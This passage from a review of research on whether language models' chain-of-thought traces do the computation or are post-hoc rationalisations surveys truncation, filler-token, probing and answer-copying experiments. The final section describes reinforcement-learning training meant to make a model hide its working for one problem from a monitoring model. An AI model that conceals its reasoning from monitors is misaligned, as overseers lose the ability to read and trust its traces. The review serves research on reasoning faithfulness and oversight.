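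More generally, forcing an immediate answer can give a step a score close to zero even if the model needs that step. Changing 21 to 23 in the first sentence about the pupils might leave the probability of the answer 70 at about 0.10, because the model hasn't yet got far enough to find the answer either way. If it carried on, the altered number could change the total and then the final answer. The score would not reflect that effect, so a low score early in a trace is poor evidence that a step is decorative.

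Zhao and colleagues report that later steps score higher on average, as one would expect if many of the low scores belong to early steps of this kind. The commitment boundary suggests the opposite, that idle text should be concentrated near the end. The sufficiency term may partly explain the higher late scores, because a late step that restates the answer can let the model recover it when all the earlier numbers are wrong, even though the step adds nothing when they are right.

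### Deleting the low-scoring steps

Two steps might each score low only because either can make up for the loss of the other, so the model may still need one of them. To test this, Zhao and colleagues removed many steps at once and gave the model the rest of its trace. For Nemotron3-Super-120B, removing up to half of the steps, starting with the lowest-scoring, largely preserved its accuracy, while removing the highest-scoring steps lowered it quickly. The scores therefore distinguish steps that the model needs to read from steps that it doesn't.

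If someone deleted every sentence about the pupils except the fourth, a model would still answer 70, because the fourth contains the result. But the model might have needed to write the first three sentences to produce the fourth.

Zhao and colleagues partly answered this with a further experiment. They taught a smaller model, Nemotron3-Nano-30B, to write shorter traces by training it on 300 traces from which they had removed the lowest-scoring half of the steps. Its accuracy on mathematics problems stayed at 88%, while its average trace fell from 732 tokens to 488. They describe this as a 66% reduction, but it is only a third. On easier word problems, traces became a fifth shorter and accuracy rose from 76% to 87%.

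This is good evidence that the model could do without a fair amount of the text it had been writing. It is weaker evidence that the text had no effect on the model's answers, since the training may also have taught the model to do more of its reasoning without writing it out.

### A "reasoning horizon" near the end of the trace

Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026) claim in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* that the influence of a trace fades at a consistent point. They tested three older non-reasoning models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on three tasks. GSM8K consists of grade-school math word problems. In Dyck-n, the model sees a string of nested brackets and must predict which bracket should close next. In PrOntoQA, it is given rules about invented categories, such as "Every wumpus is a zumpus", and must decide whether a conclusion is true or false.

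For each trace, they corrupted one step, deleted everything after it and measured the model's confidence in the correct answer. They define confidence as the lead that the correct answer has over the best wrong one, in the raw scores that the model turns into probabilities, and rescale it so that they can compare models. If L is this lead, then

loss of confidence = 100 × (L with the original trace − L with the corrupted trace) / |L with the original trace|

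If the lead fell from 4 to 1, the loss would be 75%. The reasoning horizon is the step at which corruption causes the largest average loss, leaving out the first step. Ye and colleagues say that this comes 70–85% of the way through the trace, and that later steps contribute little or do harm. Their own results, with percentages added, are less consistent:

| Task | Steps | Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | Gemma-2-9B |
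|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 8 | 6 (75%) | 5 (63%) | 6 (75%) |
| Dyck-n | 12 | 11 (92%) | 11 (92%) | 9 (75%) |
| PrOntoQA | 16 | 16 (100%) | 16 (100%) | 11 (69%) |

Only three of the nine horizons fall between 70% and 85%, and one of those is for Gemma on the bracket task, where its accuracy was 0%. For two models on PrOntoQA, the most influential step was the last one, so there was no later text that could be idle. Any set of traces will also have a horizon of this kind, because some step always has the largest average loss.

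Ye and colleagues acknowledge another weakness in the method. They delete everything after the corrupted step, so a small loss could mean either that the model doesn't rely on that step or that the earlier steps were already enough.

The average losses varied far more between tasks and models than the position of the horizon did. On GSM8K, corruption reduced Llama's and DeepSeek's leads by about 96%. On PrOntoQA, it reduced DeepSeek's lead by 84% and Llama's by 21%, while Gemma's grew by about 52%. Gemma got 99% of the PrOntoQA questions right, so Ye and colleagues conclude that it had computed its answers in advance and that its traces were rationalisations.

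Corrupting a step in Gemma's trace changed its confidence by a large amount, which shows that the text affected the model, though not in the intended direction. If the trace had no effect, Gemma's confidence should have stayed roughly the same. One possible reason for the direction of the change is that some corruptions negate a sentence, as in "No wumpus is a zumpus". When the correct answer is "False", a negative sentence could make the model more confident in that answer.

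### An early answer can still come from the trace

If the horizon really lay at 70–85%, most of the trace would come before it. Scalena and colleagues' figures for gemma-4-26B imply a much longer idle part, but even 13% of an 8,000-token trace is more than 1,000 tokens of reasoning, many times the length of the complete traces Lanham and colleagues studied. Most of this evidence is about when the answer settles, not whether the model could have reached it without writing anything.

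Researchers who argue that much of the trace follows a settled answer accept many of these points. Scalena and colleagues say that the steps before the boundary causally shape the answer. Zhao and colleagues found influential and decorative steps mixed together in the same traces, and their pruning experiment depends on some steps being necessary. In the trace about the pupils, the subtraction produced 70, and the check was post-hoc.

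Showing that a whole trace is post-hoc would require evidence that the answer was fixed before the first sentence. The small gains on AI2D suggest this for many diagram questions, as do probes that can detect a model's answer early in its trace on easy questions. The commitment boundary can't provide this evidence because of how Scalena and colleagues chose their traces. They also caution that text after the boundary may have uses that a forced answer would not reveal, such as adjusting the model's confidence or helping it with later questions in the same conversation.

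## The view that the trace carries out the computation

On the view that the trace carries out the computation, a model produces its answer by writing the trace, and each written result helps it find the next. The model may still keep writing long after its answer has settled. Some of the evidence for this view comes from experiments, but the most general argument for it comes from the structure of the models.

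### How far one pass can go

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text through a fixed stack of layers. At each position, a layer can use only what the layer below computed at that position and earlier ones. A model with 40 layers can therefore perform only a limited number of sequential steps each time it produces a token. A longer question gives each layer more to process in parallel, but it doesn't add layers. If the model writes down a result, it can process that result through all 40 layers when it produces the next token.

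Suppose five cups stand in the order ABCDE. A "left turn" moves the first cup to second place, the second to third and the third to first. A "right turn" does the same to the cups in third, fourth and fifth place. Here is what happens after four turns:

| Turn | Order afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | ABCDE |
| Left | CABDE |
| Right | CAEBD |
| Left | ECABD |
| Right | ECDAB |

Two left turns followed by two right turns would give BCDEA instead, so it isn't enough to count the turns of each kind. But if someone moves the hand of a clock forward 3 hours, then 5, then 11, only the total matters, and a model can add up all the numbers at once.

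A model that writes the order after every turn only has to work out one turn at a time. A model that writes nothing has to combine all the turns within its layers. It could combine them in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on, so that eight turns need three rounds and about a thousand need ten. Because the number of layers is fixed, a long enough sequence should need more rounds than a single pass can carry out. But the number of rounds grows slowly with the length of the sequence, so a large model might in principle track quite a long sequence without writing anything.

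### What the theorems prove

William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal made part of this argument precise in 2023. They proved that a circuit of fixed depth can compute anything that a transformer of fixed depth computes in one pass. The circuit's size grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length, and its gates can test whether the number of inputs that are on reaches a threshold. The theorem assumes that the transformer stores each value using a number of bits that grows only with the logarithm of the input length.

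Circuits like these can multiply, divide and sort. Computer scientists believe, but have not proved, that they can't track the five cups through arbitrarily long sequences. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) assumed that the number of bits stays fixed, which makes a single pass weaker. Under that assumption, a single pass can't tell whether a long string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s, and this result doesn't depend on an unproved conjecture.

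Both papers also showed that transformers that write enough intermediate tokens can solve problems that no transformer can solve in a single pass. These theorems establish that a suitable transformer exists, but not that training would find it or that a particular model uses the trace it has written. For example, a model could list the order of the cups after each of four turns and still get its answer without using the list, because four turns are few enough to combine in one pass.

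### A ceiling on accuracy without the trace

He, Fan and colleagues (2026) ask in *Ceiling of a Task* how well a trained transformer could do without the content of its trace. They call a circuit shallow if its depth is fixed, and define a task's ceiling as the best accuracy any shallow circuit of a given depth and size can reach.

Suppose an experimenter replaces a finished trace with dots. The model may have gone through thousands of cycles to write the original, but its answer now depends only on the question and the dots. One pass produces that answer, and one pass is a shallow circuit, so accuracy can't exceed the ceiling. The same holds for random words, a repeated copy of the question, or any other simple replacement that ignores what the model wrote. This gives a lower bound on the damage:

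accuracy lost ≥ accuracy with the trace − ceiling

If a model scores 0.90 on a task where a single pass can score at most 0.30, replacing its trace must lower its accuracy by at least 0.60, however the model was trained. This goes further than the earlier theorems, because any model that beats the single-pass limit must be using its trace. For such tasks, it also rules out the version of the post-hoc view in which the model fixes all its answers before the first word of the trace. A single pass would then have produced those answers, so the model's accuracy could not exceed the limit.

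A second theorem concerns shallow procedures that imitate the model's traces. He and colleagues measure the difference between the imitations and the model's own traces by total variation distance, which is 0 if the two sources produce every trace with the same probability and 1 if they never produce the same trace. This distance must be at least as large as the model's lead over the ceiling, which is 0.60 in the example above. A successful trace must therefore contain work that builds on earlier work, over a number of rounds that grows with the problem.

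Their third theorem is that a shallow circuit can find the answer from the question and the completed trace, because the model itself needs only one more pass to answer. None of the theorems requires the trace to be honest or readable, so all three could hold for a model that writes in a private code.

For the cups, the ceiling is 1 in 60, the accuracy of guessing, because turns like these can produce 60 different orders. This holds only for long enough sequences, and only if a slightly stronger version of the unproved conjecture is true. The theorems don't establish how long a sequence must be for a given model. At any one length, a large enough circuit could store every answer. Nobody knows the ceilings for ordinary tests of mathematics or science, so the theorems can't be used to show that a model needs its trace for those tests.

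### Small models that track permutations

He and colleagues trained small transformers, mostly with four layers, on four tasks of this kind. In each task, the model must work out the combined result of a sequence of moves. Models trained to write the running result after every move tracked the cups perfectly for up to 128 moves. Replacing the trace with filler, random tokens or a fixed template reduced accuracy to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the same as guessing.

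This drop supports the depth argument less than it seems to, because accuracy also fell to chance on a task that works like a clock, where a single pass could in principle get every answer right. The models had learned to find the answer only by reading it from a trace.

Models trained from the start to work without a trace are a better test. He and colleagues gave these models the correct running result as a training target at every position, so that they had every chance to learn the task. Here is how the four-layer models did on sequences of 128 moves:

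| Task | Guessing | Ceiling | Accuracy without a trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clock with 60 positions | 1/60 | 1 | about 1 |
| A mixed task, where order matters but a shortcut exists | 1/60 | 1 | about 1/4 |
| All 120 orders of five objects | 1/120 | 1/60 | about 1/60 |
| The 60 orders that the cups can reach | 1/60 | 1/60 | about 1/60 |

The models came close to the ceiling on three of the tasks but fell far short on the mixed task, because they never learned the complete shortcut during training. A model that doesn't write a trace can therefore fail a task even when the task doesn't require one.

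Adding layers helped roughly as expected from the depth argument. Without a trace, two-layer models could follow about the first 8 moves of the cup task, four-layer models about 30, and eight-layer models about 110.

Another experiment by He and colleagues is less convincing. They trained four-layer models to write only some of the running results, such as every second or fourth, and none of the models did better than guessing. They conclude that a trace helps only when its length grows with the input. But a trace with every second result does grow with the input, and a four-layer model can combine about 30 moves in one pass, so combining two should be easy. The models probably failed to learn the task rather than reached a limit on what one pass can do.

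### Erasing and shuffling the traces of larger models

He and colleagues also put the permutation task into words for four Qwen3 reasoning models from Alibaba, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. An object starts in a named orientation, the prompt lists the rotations and the effect of each, and the model has to name the final orientation. For comparison, they tested the clock task in the same wording, and a task in which the model counts the marked items in a list. Here are the results for the largest model, Qwen3-32B, with its own trace and with filler of the same length:

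| Task | Length 4: trace / filler | Length 8: trace / filler | Length 16: trace / filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutations | 62% / 1% | 29% / 1% | 4% / 2% |
| Clock | 60% / 1% | 14% / 1% | 1% / 1% |
| Counting | 99% / 97% | 97% / 38% | 97% / 17% |

He and colleagues expected filler to do little harm on the clock and counting tasks, where a single pass could succeed, but they report that they were wrong. The results therefore don't confirm that the ceiling explains the drop on permutations, and the theorems don't apply to sequences of only four moves anyway. The results are still good evidence that these models used their traces. Qwen3-32B depended on its trace even for counting 16 items, which a suitable network could do without one.

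They ran similar tests on mathematics problems, using Qwen3-32B and three smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. On MATH-500, filler lowered accuracy by 52 to 60 percentage points, to between 13% and 33%. On the harder AIME problems, which they gave only to Qwen3-32B, filler lowered accuracy by 82 points on the 2024 set and 69 points on the 2025 set.

Putting the sentences of a trace in random order changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points, even though the steps no longer followed from one another. The trace can still be a step-by-step computation, because the model had already done the computation before the sentences were shuffled and only had to find the one that states the answer. This test therefore doesn't show whether the order mattered while the model was writing.

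The truncation results say more about the writing. He and colleagues cut Qwen3-32B's traces on AIME 2024 and checked whether the correct answer had already appeared in the text:

| Share of the trace kept | Correct answers | Traces that already contain the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 13% | 16% |
| 50% | 33% | 38% |
| 75% | 60% | 68% |

The model could seldom give the right answer much before writing it in the trace, which would be surprising if it had the answer from the start. But the two columns are averages, so they don't show that the same problems account for both. A short number might also appear in a trace by coincidence.

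Shuffling the trace's individual tokens reduced accuracy as much as removing the trace. He and colleagues say that the model can't put the tokens back in order in one pass. Their appendix supports a more cautious interpretation. They prove there that two transformers can write identical traces, yet when the tokens are shuffled, one loses no accuracy and the other falls almost to guessing. A drop in accuracy after shuffling may therefore show only that the model can't handle text unlike anything it would write.

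### The runs with reinforcement learning

The theorems apply however a model was trained. To check this, He and colleagues applied outcome-based reinforcement learning to four-layer models that already had some training on written traces for the cup task. The resulting models were 71% to 80% accurate on sequences of 32 moves. Erasing their traces reduced accuracy to between 1.4% and 1.9%.

They also trained Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters on mathematics problems. In most runs, they rewarded either correct answers or, as a comparison, answers chosen at random. They saved 22 versions at different points in training and tested them on MATH-500. For 19 of these, accuracy was between 56% and 95% with the trace and between 19% and 33% with filler. The results were similar for both kinds of reward.

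He and colleagues leave the other three versions out of their main comparison because their answers didn't depend on the trace. Two got almost everything wrong. The third, which they had trained with random rewards, scored 32.5% no matter what they put in place of its trace. Leaving them out makes dependence on the trace look more uniform than it was. The results also don't include the same models before reinforcement learning, so they can't show whether the training made the answers depend more on the trace.

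### Finding the sub-answers inside the model

Erasing a trace shows that the model needed something in it, but not what the model was computing as it wrote. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, looked for intermediate results in the models' internal activations. They used short arithmetic problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?". Three worked examples taught each model to write its trace in a fixed form:

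1. A = 1 + B
2. B = 2 + 3
3. B = 5
4. A = 1 + B
5. A = 1 + 5
6. A = 6

Kudo and colleagues trained a separate probe for every position, layer and variable. If a probe can predict from the activations that B is 5, the model has probably worked out B by that point. For Qwen2.5-7B, the best probes on the question predicted B correctly about half the time and A only 18% of the time. Accuracy first passed 90% in the lines of the trace that state the values, the third line for B and the sixth for A. The same pattern appeared in all nine models they tested, which had 3 to 34 billion parameters. When they added a variable that the model didn't need, the probes for Qwen2.5-7B never predicted its value correctly more than 44% of the time.

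A probe can detect information that the model never uses, so Kudo and colleagues also intervened on the model's activations. They ran Qwen2.5-7B on two problems with different answers and copied activations from one run into the other, one equation and four layers at a time. If the answer changed to that of the other problem, the copied activations had affected it. Activations from the trace often changed the final answer, while those from the question had only a limited effect. The 5 in "A = 1 + 5" depended strongly on the activations at "B = 5" and hardly at all on those at "B = 2 + 3", so the model seems to have reused the written result instead of redoing the sum.

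The words of the trace stayed the same during these interventions. A small effect from the question therefore means that the direct path was weak, though the question may still have influenced what the model wrote. The direct path was somewhat stronger in some other model families, where the activations from the question slightly affected the value of B.

Kudo and colleagues wanted problems that would require a trace, but Qwen2.5-7B still got 78% of them right when the worked examples gave answers without one. A probe on the question found A 41% of the time in that format, 35% when the trace stated only the two results, and 18% with the full trace. The model may do more of the calculation in advance when it won't have room to write it down. If so, the fact that it can answer without a trace doesn't mean that it relies on that ability whenever it writes one.

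This is some of the most direct evidence for the view that traces carry out the computation, since it follows particular values from one written line to the next. But the problems were tiny and the examples specified every line of the solution, so we can't tell from it whether the same thing happens in a long trace that a reasoning model writes in ordinary language.

### Content or merely extra text

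In *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026) tested traces of that kind. They used three Qwen3 models and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b on GPQA Diamond and on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question. They ran a truncation test, increasing the share of the trace they kept from none to all in steps of a tenth, and recorded the probability the model assigned to each option.

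Without a trace, the models got 31–42% of the GPQA Diamond questions right, compared with 25% for guessing. With the full trace, they got 49–73%. On MMLU-Pro, accuracy rose from 40–50% to 61–79%. The largest gains came in the last 40% of the trace. These results are compatible with the sudden commitment that Scalena and colleagues found, because average accuracy over many questions can climb steadily even if the model settles on each answer in a single step.

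Three controls, all matched to the original trace in length, helped to identify what produced these gains:

| Text in place of the full trace | What it keeps | Change in accuracy from no trace (points) |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own trace | Everything | +18.1 to +33.1 |
| Random tokens | Length | −3.9 to +4.2 |
| A trace from another question | Length and the form of an argument | −18.4 to +3.0 |
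| The model's own trace with its tokens shuffled | Length and vocabulary | +0.3 to +10.8 |

Most of the gain required a coherent trace about the question. Extra text and text that merely looked like reasoning didn't help much. The shuffled tokens kept some of the benefit, perhaps because they still included words that pointed towards the right option. Like the filler test that Lanham and colleagues ran, these controls can't rule out a benefit from extra computation that a model gets only while writing its own text.

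The controls also don't rule out that the model copied its answer from the end of the trace. But on many of these questions, the model couldn't give the right answer until it had written the trace, so even if it copied the answer, it had found it while writing. The trace didn't always help, since on 7–11% of the GPQA Diamond questions the model's immediate answer was right but its answer after the full trace was wrong.

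Ballon and colleagues then took questions that one model would have answered wrongly and gave its partial traces to a second, generally stronger model. On GPQA Diamond, when the second model had to answer at once, it repeated the same wrong answer 28–51% of the time after seeing a fifth of the trace and 50–66% after seeing four-fifths. The second model had no access to the first model's activations, so any influence had to come through the text. Some of the repetition might have occurred without the trace, because a question that misleads one model may also mislead another.

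The second model did better when it could keep reasoning before it answered. After a fifth of the faulty trace, it reached the correct answer 43–68% of the time if it could keep reasoning, and 21–34% if it had to answer at once. After four-fifths, the figures were 26–50% and 16–25%. Further reasoning could often overcome any influence the faulty text had on the answer.

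## The view that the trace affects the answer by something other than its reasoning

A trace can affect an answer without its reasoning having any effect. Suppose a shop has 12 boxes of 8 candles, 15 of the candles break, and the question is how many unbroken candles are left. A model might write:

1. There are 12 × 8 = 96 candles.
2. 96 − 15 = 81 are left.
3. The answer is 81.

The model then gives 81 as its final answer. It may have followed the multiplication and the subtraction, or it may have copied the number from the last line without using the other two. The three lines also gave the model extra tokens to compute over, which it could have used for a calculation unrelated to the words. Or the wording might carry information that a human reader would miss.

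On this view, the final answer depends on the trace but not on the inferences written in it. Cutting a trace short can't test this, because it removes the reasoning, the stated answer and the extra tokens together. An experimenter has to change one of them and keep the others fixed.

### Copying a stated answer

Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, separated the stated answer from the working. The experiments used worked GSM8K solutions, most of which end with a line such as "The answer is 24". Garcia corrupted the first, middle or last third of each solution by adding one to numbers and swapping operations such as plus and minus, then asked a model for the answer.

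For Qwen 2.5-3B, a small model, corrupting the first or middle third of the solution did no harm, but corrupting the last third reduced accuracy from 97% to 21%. This drop occurred mostly because the model repeated a corrupted answer line, not because the last reasoning steps were corrupted. When Garcia removed only the answer line and repeated the test, corrupting the last third reduced accuracy from 96% to 92%. The model still used the rest of the solution, since it could answer only 6% of the questions without one.

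This single-author preprint is untidy in places. It is inconsistent about whether the 76-point figure comes from 100 problems or 300. With the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, replacing the answer line with a neutral sentence cut accuracy from 61% to 27% before any corruption, and corrupting the last third then raised accuracy. Garcia instead relies on 76 problems that this model got right in both formats. On those problems, replacing the answer line reduced the effect of corruption from 97 points to 11.

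A cleaner experiment crossed right and wrong working with right and wrong answer lines:

| Working | Answer line | Qwen 2.5-3B: correct | Qwen3-8B: correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong | Right | 95% | 99% |
| Right | Wrong | 40% | 35% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2% | 5% |

Garcia concludes that the answer line matters far more than the working, which is true of these models. But the top two rows make the working look less important than it was, because the models are already nearly perfect when the answer line is right, and good working can add little. When the line is wrong, good working raises accuracy by 38 points for one model and 31 for the other.

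Garcia also tested a wider range of models on traces with correct working but a wrong answer line. In the candle example, the trace would contain both correct calculations, followed by something like "The answer is 84".

| Model | Gave the wrong line's answer | Gave the right answer | Right with no solution shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-3B | 63% | 28% | 6% |
| Phi-3-mini (3.8B) | 47% | 0% | 8% |
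| Qwen 2.5-7B | 100% | 0% | 5% |
| Mistral-7B | 98% | 2% | 5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 48% | 52% | 8% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 30% | 39% | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5-32B | 1% | 94% | 30% |

The rows aren't strictly comparable, because Garcia used different problems and a more forceful wrong line for some models. The 100% figure also includes answers that had the wrong line's digits with a stray minus sign. Without them it falls to 30%, though none of the model's answers were correct. On the same 100 problems in the same format, larger Qwen 2.5 models copied the wrong line much less often, with rates of 59% at 7 billion parameters, 6% at 14 billion and 1% at 32 billion. The 32-billion-parameter model was right 64 percentage points more often with the solution than without one, even though the solution's only explicit answer line was wrong, so it must have used the working. But it may not have followed every step, because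 the last calculation still contained the right number.

The position of the wrong answer mattered too. When Garcia moved it to a heading above the question, Qwen 2.5-7B adopted it only 2% of the time. The effect also occurred outside arithmetic. Qwen 2.5-3B followed a wrong last line on 76% of 150 common-sense questions with answers in words.

Liu (2026), in *The Readout Shortcut*, examined what makes models more likely to copy a number at the end of a trace. The main experiments used three models with 1 to 2 billion parameters, also on GSM8K. Liu took traces that ended in the right answer and added a wrong number after it. Two of the models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B, copied the wrong number 89% and 88% of the time when it followed "the answer is", but only 21% and 34% of the time when it followed "Note:". Copying therefore depended on whether the number was presented as an answer,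 not only on whether it was the most recent one.

Having a number to copy can also stop a model from using reasoning it could otherwise have used. When Liu left the earlier steps correct but replaced the final answer with a wrong number, Qwen2.5-1.5B was right 8% of the time. When Liu instead cut off the trace just before the answer first appeared, it was right 40% of the time, compared with 11% without any trace. The model could finish some calculations from the correct steps, but it rarely did so when the trace gave a wrong answer to repeat. The other two models showed the same pattern with smaller gains.

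Another piece of Liu's evidence is weaker than it looks. When the models wrote their own traces, their final answers matched the last number in the trace about 97% of the time, and over 90% of the time even when those answers were wrong. Liu argues that if a model had computed its answer, its errors would match other numbers in the trace. But a model that miscalculates would normally write its wrong result at the end of the trace and then repeat it as its final answer, so the match doesn't show whether the working produced the number.

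Liu and Garcia got different results for slightly larger models. In Liu's test, Qwen2.5-7B copied the wrong number only 9.5% of the time, compared with the 59% to 100% that Garcia found. One possible reason is that Liu left the right answer line in the trace and added a wrong one after it, whereas Garcia replaced the right line. A model that sees both may recognize that the second is out of place.

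Reasoning models can make the same mistake, even though they have the chance to check. In *Process or Result?*, Cui, Hooi and colleagues (2025) had DeepSeek-R1 multiply 38,697,082 by 4,133,991, and it correctly got 159,973,388,714,262. The researchers then changed one digit of the result in its trace, making it a million too large, and gave the trace back to the model with the question. The model wrote out new working that ended with the addition of two correct numbers, but it got the total wrong by exactly a million.

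They repeated this on six word problems, again changing one digit. DeepSeek-R1, Kimi k1.5 and Doubao adopted the altered result every time, OpenAI's o1 did so in about a third of cases, and o3-mini never did. Telling Kimi k1.5 and Doubao that the earlier thinking was wrong and should be ignored made no difference. However, all of the traces came from DeepSeek-R1, and the models received them as part of the prompt under the words "Below is your previous thought". A model may be more likely to follow text from a user than its own half-finished reasoning. The test also used only six problems, and newer models have replaced all five.

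### Copying an answer that the trace worked out

A model that copies its final answer from the end of its trace may still have needed the rest of the trace to find it. A person might do a sum on scrap paper and then copy the result into a form. They will enter the wrong number if somebody alters the last line before they copy it, but if nobody does, the number they enter still comes from the sum.

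Garcia tested whether the models had their answers before they did the working. Qwen 2.5-3B and Qwen 2.5-7B wrote their own solutions to 200 GSM8K problems, and Garcia interrupted them after each step and demanded an answer:

| Interrupted after | Qwen 2.5-3B: correct | Qwen 2.5-7B: correct |
|---|---|---|
| No steps | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Step 1 | 2% | 2% |
| Step 2 | 14% | 8% |
| Step 3 | 27% | 14% |
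| Step 4 | 24% | 16% |
| The whole solution | 56% | 49% |

After the first step, each model could correctly answer only about 4% of the problems it eventually got right. Garcia concludes from this that the answer is not fixed before the reasoning begins, and that these models use their steps to compute the answer as they write but rely on the stated answer when they read a finished solution. Liu makes no claim about what happens while a model writes.

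Garcia's low final scores are a reason for caution, because Liu measured Qwen2.5-7B at 89% on problems from the same test. Garcia's prompts or method of extracting answers may have lowered every figure in the table. But the general pattern agrees with Kudo and colleagues' probe results.

Copying is therefore a bigger problem for the experiments than for the idea that traces carry out computation. If a trace ends with its answer, corrupting the end will have a large effect wherever the model computed that answer. Garcia recommends that experimenters first check that the model does much better with the trace than with the question alone, then report where the trace states its answer, and corrupt the beginning, middle and end separately. If the traces end with an answer line, Garcia recommends repeating the test without it.

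Garcia presents the experiment on the 3-billion-parameter model as a replication of Lanham and colleagues' method. In Lanham and colleagues' error-insertion test, however, the model wrote a new continuation after the inserted mistake, including its own answer line. The problem mainly affects tests that edit a finished trace and immediately ask for an answer. It could also affect truncation tests, because the last sentence restored to a trace often states the answer.

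Garcia also tested 60 invented problems whose solutions gave the necessary quantities at the start and did not restate the answer at the end, so there was no answer to copy. Corrupting the first third of the solution reduced Phi-3-mini's accuracy from 80% to 3%, while corrupting the last third reduced it only to 70%. Garcia interprets this as more evidence that corruption matters wherever the answer appears. But the first third contained the quantities, not the answer, so a better explanation is that the model was using them to calculate the answer.

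### Extra computation

The dots that Lanham and colleagues used as filler did not help their model, but other models have since benefited from filler.

The first exception was a tiny model, with 34 million parameters, trained for the purpose in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*. It received a list of digit pairs and had to say whether any three of them had first digits that added up to a multiple of 10 and second digits that did too. For example, the list 01, 10, 73, 27 contains such a triple, because the first digits of 10, 73 and 27 add up to 10, and so do the second digits. After training on this task, the model could reach perfect accuracy when it had a row of dots before its answer, while a model without dots did badly on longer lists.

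A model could use the dots by adding a different pair of entries at each one, checking in the next layer whether a third entry completes the triple, and then collecting the results at the answer. It can add and check at all of the dots at once, so the dots allow more work in parallel but no more steps in sequence. The limits on a single pass therefore still apply to tasks such as tracking the five cups.

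The small model also learned to use dots only when its training included written solutions that split the problem into parts that could be solved in parallel. Solutions in which each step depended on earlier results did not help. Ordinary written reasoning is mostly sequential in this way, so it was doubtful that a general-purpose language model would learn to use filler such as dots.

Some now do so without special training. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, report a finding by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt that writing out 300 counting tokens before the answer raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on questions that combine three facts from 18% to 34%. They then tested two large open-weight models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, on simpler problems with filler between the question and the answer. Here are some of the results:

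| Example of the task | Model | Without filler | With filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| The age at which Mozart died, plus 93 | DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 72% |
| The atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon | Kimi K2 | 27% | 36% |
| The last letter of the capital of Haryana | DeepSeek V3 | 61% | 70% |
| A chain of equations with invented variable names | DeepSeek V3 | 31% | 61% |

Dots, numbers in order and the alphabet worked about equally well as filler on the Mozart task, but filler placed before the question did not help. Kimi K2.5, a reasoning model with its reasoning switched off, also improved on the equations with filler, from 31% to 46%.

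Brauer and colleagues also converted the models' internal activations at the filler positions into the tokens they most resembled. When DeepSeek V3 added two atomic numbers correctly, the first number tended to appear at the early dots, the second at later ones, and the total just before the answer. When it got the sum wrong, both numbers were usually still there but the total was missing.

To test whether the answer depended on these hidden values, they took pairs of problems such as the Mozart one, with the same number to add but a different fact to recall. They copied the model's stored values at 100 dots from the first problem into the second, leaving the text unchanged. The first problem's answer rose from about 96th to 11th in the model's ranking of possible answers, and the model gave that answer 13% of the time. The dots were identical in both problems, so only the hidden values could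 have caused the change.

Some gains from filler come from something other than extra work on the question. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) tested 13 models on mental arithmetic, with ten worked examples and the numbers from 1 to 100 as filler. Claude Opus 4.5 improved from 46% to 57% on nested arithmetic and from 72% to 82% on four-digit multiplication. DeepSeek V3.2 improved only on multiplication, and GLM-5 and Qwen3-235B didn't improve significantly on either task.

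Different kinds of filler had very different effects. Lists of animals or fruits reduced Qwen3.5-397B's multiplication accuracy from about 90% to almost zero, because the model stopped giving short answers. For Qwen3-235B, the kinds of filler that helped most when the prompt included ten worked examples did the most harm when it included none. In one multiplication test, filler still helped this model when Baherwani and colleagues prevented the filler positions from receiving any information about the question. The model could not have used those positions to work on the problem, so the filler must have helped in some other way, perhaps by changing how the model distributed its attention.

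The early null result therefore doesn't show that extra computation is useless to language models in general, but the newer results don't show that it accounts for most of an ordinary trace's effect. Baherwani and colleagues say that filler helps much less than written reasoning on the same problems. When Ballon and colleagues replaced long traces with random tokens, most of the benefit disappeared.

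The model's activations also look different with written reasoning than with dots. On the chain of equations, Brauer and colleagues found that each intermediate value appeared in DeepSeek V3's activations just before the model wrote it. With dots, the values appeared in the order the model would have computed them in a single pass, but spread over more positions. They compared the two only by eye and on one task, but the difference is what we would expect if written steps let the model build on earlier results and dots mostly give it more room to compute.

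Repeating the question also adds text without adding reasoning. In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2025), models answering without reasoning performed better in 47 of 70 tests when given the prompt twice, and worse in none. The second copy lets a model process the opening of the question with the whole question available, which it can't do in the first copy.

This could explain part of the benefit of ordinary traces, because reasoning models often begin by restating the question. Giving the prompt twice made little or no difference with reasoning switched on. The models may already have had this benefit from their restatements, or their reasoning may have made the second copy unnecessary.

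### Information in the wording

The paraphrase tests described earlier don't settle whether a trace's wording carries hidden information. Anthropic's training on reworded traces suggests that the wording carries little, at least in mathematics. Von Recum and colleagues found that rewording did some harm, but that doesn't establish that the original wording contained a code. A paraphrase can also blur a useful detail or leave the model with text in a style unlike its own, which it can't easily continue.

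Baherwani and colleagues tried to train a model to hide information in its trace. They gave Qwen3-235B two word problems at once, and it wrote a trace for each before answering both. They used reinforcement learning to reward a correct answer to the second problem, with a penalty if a monitoring model found anything relevant to that problem in the first trace. A model able to hide its working might have disguised calculations for the second problem as reasoning about the first.

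The model wrote first traces with almost no content and got 97% of the second answers right. Deleting the first trace reduced this to 94%, but replacing it with a single random token brought accuracy back to 97%. The model needed some token in that position as a cue, but not a particular one.

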